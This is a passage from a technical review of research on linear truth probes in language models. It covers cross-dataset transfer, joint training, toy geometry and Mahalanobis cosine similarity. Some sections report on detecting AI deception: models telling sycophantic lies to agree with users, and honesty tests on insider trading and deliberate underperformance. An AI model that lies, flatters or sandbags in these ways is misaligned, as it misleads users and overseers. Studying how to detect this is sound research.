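Orgad's four models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Marks and Tegmark compared Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and found that probes transferred better in the larger ones. They suggested that small models represent surface features of a text, while larger ones also represent more abstract properties that very different texts can share.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found a similar trend with negation. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version. Bao and colleagues conclude that consistent truth directions emerge only in capable models.

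The bar was low, because any AUC above 0.5 counted as success. Training must matter as well as size, since Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are nearly the same size, yet the older model had no successes and the newer one had four. Bao and colleagues also probed the 8-billion-parameter model at layer 12 or 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions level, so a badly placed probe could explain some of the apparent weakness of small models.

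Bao and colleagues' other experiments make model size look less important. They trained probes only on simple factual statements, then applied them to answers that Llama-3.1-8B had written to TriviaQA questions. Overall, 55% of the sampled answers were correct, compared with 64% of those the probe accepted, which implies that only about 20% of those it rejected were correct. So even in a model the size of Orgad's, there was some transfer from statements the model read to answers it wrote. But they did not compare the probe with the model's logits, so this transfer might not pass Orgad's test.

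That kind of transfer isn't reliable either. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) ran a small pilot on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. A probe for ready-made answers scored 0.94, but the difference-in-means direction from those answers scored 0.48 on answers the model wrote itself. They also tested 25 models and found that detection improved with size, from 0.86–0.91 in models under 2 billion parameters to nearly 0.98 at 70 billion. This suggests a clearer signal in large models, but the scores don't show whether it generalizes better, because they come from training and testing on the same dataset.

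No exact repeat of Orgad's ten-dataset experiment on a larger or newer model seems to exist. The closest is the study by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, who trained and tested on every pair of their six datasets. Llama 3.3 70B transferred well across more pairs than any other model they tried. The results for probes trained on TriviaQA are more mixed:

| Tested on | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
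|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Countries of cities | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Olympic medals | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The largest model clearly outperforms both small ones only on Olympic medals. On GSM8K it is at chance, even though probes trained on GSM8K itself do reasonably well. The good scores on simple arithmetic also make the transfer Orgad found from TriviaQA to Math look less like a fluke.

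Other results from 70-billion-parameter models are also discouraging. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that most transfers between benchmarks in Llama-3.3-70B scored close to 0.5. The best transfer, 0.73, was from HaluEval to HaluBench, only one of which includes the answer text in the prompt. This contradicts their claim that probes transfer between benchmarks that are alike in this respect but not between those that differ. Haller and colleagues found that rewording degraded the signal most in Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model they tested, and least in a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters.

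How developers train a model may matter more than its size. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested whether probes trained on ordinary true and false statements could detect sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. In the chat versions of Llama, the AUC was 0.59 at 8 billion parameters and 0.62 at 70 billion, compared with 0.74 at both sizes in the base versions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found large differences between small models from different families. In Llama, probes beat always guessing the more common label by 19 percentage points on the dataset they were trained on and by 15 on others. In Gemma and Qwen, probes tested on other datasets did worse than that guess on average. Some of this gap could come from using accuracy as the measure, since a probe can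 rank answers well and still have low accuracy if its cutoff is wrong for the new dataset.

### Which explanations compete with Orgad's?

Model size and the brittleness that Haller and colleagues describe are both compatible with separate notions of truth. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters could encode several notions while larger models merge some of them, in which case Orgad's conclusion would hold only for the smaller models. A model could also encode several notions of truth and have a brittle representation of each.

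The choice of layer could explain a probe's failure to transfer between two datasets, but only if their signals align at some layer that Orgad did not use. It may well explain the odd results for Math. It probably doesn't explain most of the failures she found, given how late her best layers were and that transfer to counting still failed at layer 25.

The most serious alternative explanation is that the probes learned quirks of their training data, because such probes would be no evidence of how the model encodes truth. But quirks can't fully explain the results either, because the probes transferred among the factual datasets. The recall account is compatible with that transfer. Under this account, the signal does differ from one skill to another, but what the probes detect in factual tasks isn't a notion of truth. Running a text-only classifier on Orgad's ten datasets would show how much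 of each probe's score depends on the model's activations.

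## Is there a shared truth direction that training on one dataset misses?

A probe trained on trivia may fail on film reviews even if some other direction works for both tasks. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so many directions can separate correct from incorrect trivia answers, and training selects the one that fits trivia best. The failed transfers that Orgad and her colleagues found therefore show that their probes did not learn a shared direction, but one could still exist. The obvious way to look for it is joint training, which fits a single probe on several datasets at once.

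### A direction that affirmative sentences hide

Negation shows how a single dataset can hide a shared direction. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional plane in several Llama and Gemma models. The plane contains the two directions that Poulis and colleagues later tracked from layer to layer: a stable one, g, and one that flips in negated sentences, p. The truth directions for the two kinds of sentence are then:

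affirmative: g + p

negated: g − p

If g and p are perpendicular and equal in length, so are g + p and g − p. A probe trained on affirmative statements learns g + p and scores 0.5 on negated ones, even though g separates true from false statements of both kinds. Training on both kinds cancels p and leaves g. Bürger and colleagues learned g from simple statements and used it to detect simple lies with 95% accuracy and lies that models told in more realistic scenarios with 82% accuracy.

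Poulis's team think the plane reflects only a passing stage in the model's processing, because Bürger and colleagues worked at layer 12, before g dominates.

A reader of a summary of *Truth is Universal* on the forum LessWrong asked whether g is a feature that the model uses or just a combination of narrower ones. The paper's team replied that they could not rule out a combination, but that g had worked on topics and types of statement outside its training data.

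### Joint training with nothing to share

The reader's question applies to joint training in general. Suppose that correct and incorrect answers to task A differ only along one axis, e₁, and those to task B only along another, e₂. In each task the class means are 3 apart, and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. For any probe direction, let s be the distance between the class means along it, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Then

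AUC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The √2 is there because AUC compares two items, each with its own noise.

| Probe direction | AUC on A | AUC on B |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| e₂ | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| (e₁ + e₂)/√2 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Along the combined direction, the means are 3/√2 ≈ 2.12 apart in both tasks, which gives Φ(1.5) = 0.93. A probe trained on equal numbers of examples from A and B would learn this direction, because neither axis has an advantage. Joint training would raise accuracy on task B from the e₁ probe's 0.50 to 0.93, although the two tasks share no signal.

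The negation example has the same geometry. If g = (e₁ + e₂)/2 and p = (e₁ − e₂)/2, the directions for A and B are g + p and g − p. Two datasets alone can't distinguish a shared direction from the sum of two separate ones, but a third can. If task C separates only along e₃, the joint probe scores 0.50 on it, but if all three tasks share a component, the probe should do better. Transfer to a task left out of training is therefore stronger evidence of a shared direction than success on the training tasks.

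The drop in performance from joint training doesn't reliably show whether tasks share a truth direction either. With k unrelated tasks, s falls to 3/√k, so seven tasks would lower the AUC to 0.79. But if the means were 20 apart instead of 3, the AUC would stay above 0.99 even with ten unrelated tasks.

A few months before Orgad's paper, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested them on eight datasets from three other kinds: answering questions from memory, summarising and completing sentences. In Llama 2 7B, the probes averaged about 70% accuracy, compared with 65% for asking the model whether the answer was correct and 61% for using the answer's probability. A logistic regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA averaged 54% on the same eight datasets. Accuracy generally rose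 with the number of training tasks, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

Adding the test datasets to the training data raised the logistic regression probe's accuracy from 69% to 79%. So the probe kept about two-thirds of its margin over guessing when the target task was left out, which is hard to explain if every task has its own unrelated direction. But the probe could also have relied on a cue common to the wrong answers, such as GPT-4's style, that carries over from one dataset to the next. Liu and colleagues took the wrong answers from multiple-choice options, made them by altering correct texts, or had GPT models write them, rather than collecting them from the model being probed.

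### Seven datasets of the model's own answers

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, by Waiss Azizian and colleagues at Apple, avoids that problem because the models wrote all the answers. A language model judged each answer against the reference answer. The seven datasets were Natural Questions, TriviaQA (here with an accompanying text), SQuAD, GSM8K, SimpleQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biology) and SVAMP (simple arithmetic). The main results come from the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, at the token that ends the answer. Results were similar at an earlier layer, at the preceding token and in two other small models.

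Probes transferred among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, but those for biology and mathematics stayed isolated. To find out why, Azizian and colleagues compared the probes' weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles:

cos(w₁, w₂) = (w₁ · w₂) / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖)

Most pairs of datasets had a similarity below 0.5. Probes transferred well between TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which had a similarity above 0.7. Across all pairs, similarity correlated with transfer at 0.59, so it accounted for about 35% of the variation in transfer.

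They also trained sparse probes, using a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights that sets many weights to exactly zero. These probes performed about as well as ordinary ones, but probes for different tasks used largely different coordinates. The overlap was below 15% for most pairs of tasks and above 30% for TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

Low overlap between the coordinates that sparse probes select for two tasks is weaker evidence of separate signals than it seems, because it could partly reflect the probes' instability. When several coordinates carry much the same information, small differences in the data can change which ones keep a weight. Lee and colleagues ranked coordinates with sparse probes on five overlapping portions of the same data, and only four coordinates made the top 20 every time.

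The joint training results are more informative. On every target task, a probe trained on the other six tasks did substantially worse than the target's own probe. So did the best weighted sum of the other six tasks' probes, even with weights fitted to the target. A detector that routed each answer to some of 16 small neural networks did no better than the linear probe trained on the same six tasks. A probe trained on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than the target's own probe.

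Adding up the seven separate probes worked about as well as joint training. Azizian and colleagues take this as confirmation that the directions are nearly orthogonal, since overlapping ones would interfere. But overlap does harm only if the directions conflict. If two probes are e₁ + g and e₂ + g, their sum is e₁ + e₂ + 2g, which strengthens the shared part, g. Adding probes therefore works when the tasks have nothing in common, as in the toy case, and would also work if they had a good deal in common.

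Performance on the left-out tasks also didn't fall all the way to guessing. With their default cutoffs, probes trained on the other tasks accepted an average of 52% of the correct answers and 34% of the incorrect ones. That is poor for a detector, but it is compatible with a weak common signal. When Azizian and colleagues set the cutoff more cautiously, their strictest method accepted only 9% of incorrect answers, but also only 24% of correct ones. They conclude that models probably have several geometries of truth, which are "irreconcilable and highly task-dependent". The drops on left-out tasks are good evidence that the geometries depend on the task, but it is harder to call them irreconcilable when a joint probe nearly matches the separate ones.

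### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from similarly mixed results. Under their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, a model has some truth directions that work in every domain, some that work in several, and some that work in only one. A probe trained on one domain may learn a blend of these directions.

Their main data are true and false statements of five types: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical. They added two unusual kinds of lie. For sycophantic lies, they asked Llama 3.3 70B science questions, then asked again with an invented biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. In the matching honest case, the user preferred the model's original answer. The model agrees with the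 user in both cases, so agreement alone doesn't distinguish the lies from the honest answers.

The other set, expectation-inverted lies, puts Azaria and Mitchell's statements after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement breaks the instruction and counts as the lie. There were also three existing honesty tests, on insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-play, in which the model wrote its own responses.

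Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own domain. Probes for the five truth types transferred well to most of the honesty tests and to one another, with an AUC of 0.99 from definitional to empirical statements. They scored about 0.55 on both sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. A single probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each one as the best individual probes. Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions exist and that training on one domain fails to recover them.

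The toy case shows why this does not follow, at least if "general" means more than a sum of separate signals. Ying and colleagues trained the joint probe on examples from every domain on which they tested it. The probe also has to score true statements above false ones on the five ordinary types, but do the reverse on the expectation-inverted set, so it can't simply be detecting literal truth. It might be detecting honesty in a broader sense, or a blend of truth and obedience to the prompt. Ying and colleagues themselves allow that universal directions may be "superpositions of domain-specific ones".

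### Why ordinary cosine similarity misleads

Azizian's case for orthogonal directions rests partly on cosine similarity, which Ying and colleagues argue is the wrong measure. In their data, many pairs of probes had a cosine near zero whether or not they transferred. Even the definitional and empirical probes did. They propose Mahalanobis cosine similarity instead:

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = (w₁ᵀ Σ w₂) / (√(w₁ᵀ Σ w₁) √(w₂ᵀ Σ w₂))

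Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The result equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. For example, two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. But if the first coordinate has a variance of 100 in the test data, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the Mahalanobis version is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, because the probes' weights differ only on the second coordinate, which varies much less.

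This matters because activations vary along few directions. Ying and colleagues estimate fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192. They compared each probe with one trained on the test domain. The Mahalanobis similarity between the two probes explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUC, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%.

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) explains why the fit is so close. When the classes are balanced and well separated and the scores are normally distributed, the similarity to the best probe for the test task is approximately s/√(4 + s²), while the AUC is Φ(s/√2). Both depend only on s and level off similarly as it grows. At s = 1 the similarity is 0.45 and the AUC is 0.76, and at s = 2 they are 0.71 and 0.92. The relationship also held for classifying gender and for general language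 benchmarks, so it is a property of linear probes and isn't specific to truth. It was weaker for difference-in-means directions, where R² fell to 0.79.

A low ordinary cosine similarity is weak evidence that two tasks have separate truth signals. But a better similarity measure doesn't remove the transfer failures Azizian found. It also needs labelled data from the new task, so researchers can't use it to predict whether a probe will transfer to a task without labels.

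### Removing directions and steering with them

Ying and colleagues offer more direct evidence of a spectrum. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated this to extract five orthogonal directions. They report that these directions had strong accuracy across domains, with the first direction's accuracy ranging from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. After they also removed directions common to smaller groups of domains, probes trained on single domains still did well on their own domain but were close to chance on the others.

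In the simplest version of the toy case, removing (e₁ + e₂)/√2 leaves only e₁ − e₂, which ranks one task correctly and the other backwards, so there is no second general direction to find. Finding more than one in real data therefore means that each domain carries its signal along several directions, unless the removal was incomplete. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not ideal for complete erasure. If each domain does have several private directions, those could still add up to several "general" ones.

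In a second experiment, they used LEACE to erase everything a linear probe could use to detect one type of truth. Probes retrained on the other types still classified their own type perfectly, but transferred to some domains and failed on others. This is good evidence that the signals are partly separate, even among types of truth whose probes had transferred well before the erasure. Two tasks may have more than one truth direction even when probes transfer well between them, and may still share one when transfer is low.

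They then tested whether the directions affect a model's output. In Llama 3.1 8B, they added a direction to the activations and measured how much more probable the correct answer to a factual question was than a wrong answer of the same kind. Domain-specific directions raised the odds of the correct answer by about 5% on average, and the general direction lowered them by about 7%. The effects are small, and the test favoured factual directions because the general one also included sycophancy. Still, the result fits the idea that the general direction is a useful summary for a detector but the model doesn't rely on it.

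### Do statements and answers behave differently?

The two studies agree on more than their titles suggest. In both, probes transferred within some groups of tasks but not between other tasks, and joint probes worked on the tasks they were trained on. Azizian's team also tested joint probes on left-out tasks and saw large drops in performance, while Ying's joint probe was not tested this way. But probes trained on a single dataset transferred much better among Ying's five truth types than among Azizian's seven tasks.

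This may be because Ying and colleagues mostly probed statements given to the model, while Azizian and colleagues probed answers it generated. A false statement such as "Berlin is the capital of France" contradicts a fact the model has learned, but the model's own mistakes may leave only signs of difficulty or uncertainty, which could differ between biology and arithmetic. A small pilot on TruthfulQA by Lee and colleagues offers some support. A direction learned from supplied answers failed on the model's own answers, and it had a cosine of −0.10 with the direction learned from those answers.

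Other evidence counts against it. Lee's main experiments used only supplied answers, yet the directions from three datasets had an average cosine similarity of 0.12. By comparison, directions from two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories had a cosine similarity of 0.85. Liu and colleagues' TruthfulQA probe did badly on other datasets of supplied answers, and Ying's expectation-inverted statements were supplied too. Bürger's classifier was trained on statements that models read, and it still caught most of the lies they wrote.

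But a model that lies on purpose may well represent the correct answer, whereas a model that makes a mistake may not. The difference may depend on whether the model represents the text as false, rather than on who wrote it. Model size and layer seem less likely to explain it, because Ying's team saw a similar pattern in an 8-billion-parameter model and Azizian's team found similar failures at an earlier layer.

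None of these studies tested the hypothesis across many tasks. Researchers could do so by probing one model on both its own answers and supplied answers to the same questions from Azizian's seven datasets, leaving out each task in turn. They would also need to separate the questions the model can answer from those it can't. If probes transferred much better with supplied answers, even on questions of equal difficulty, the hypothesis would look right.
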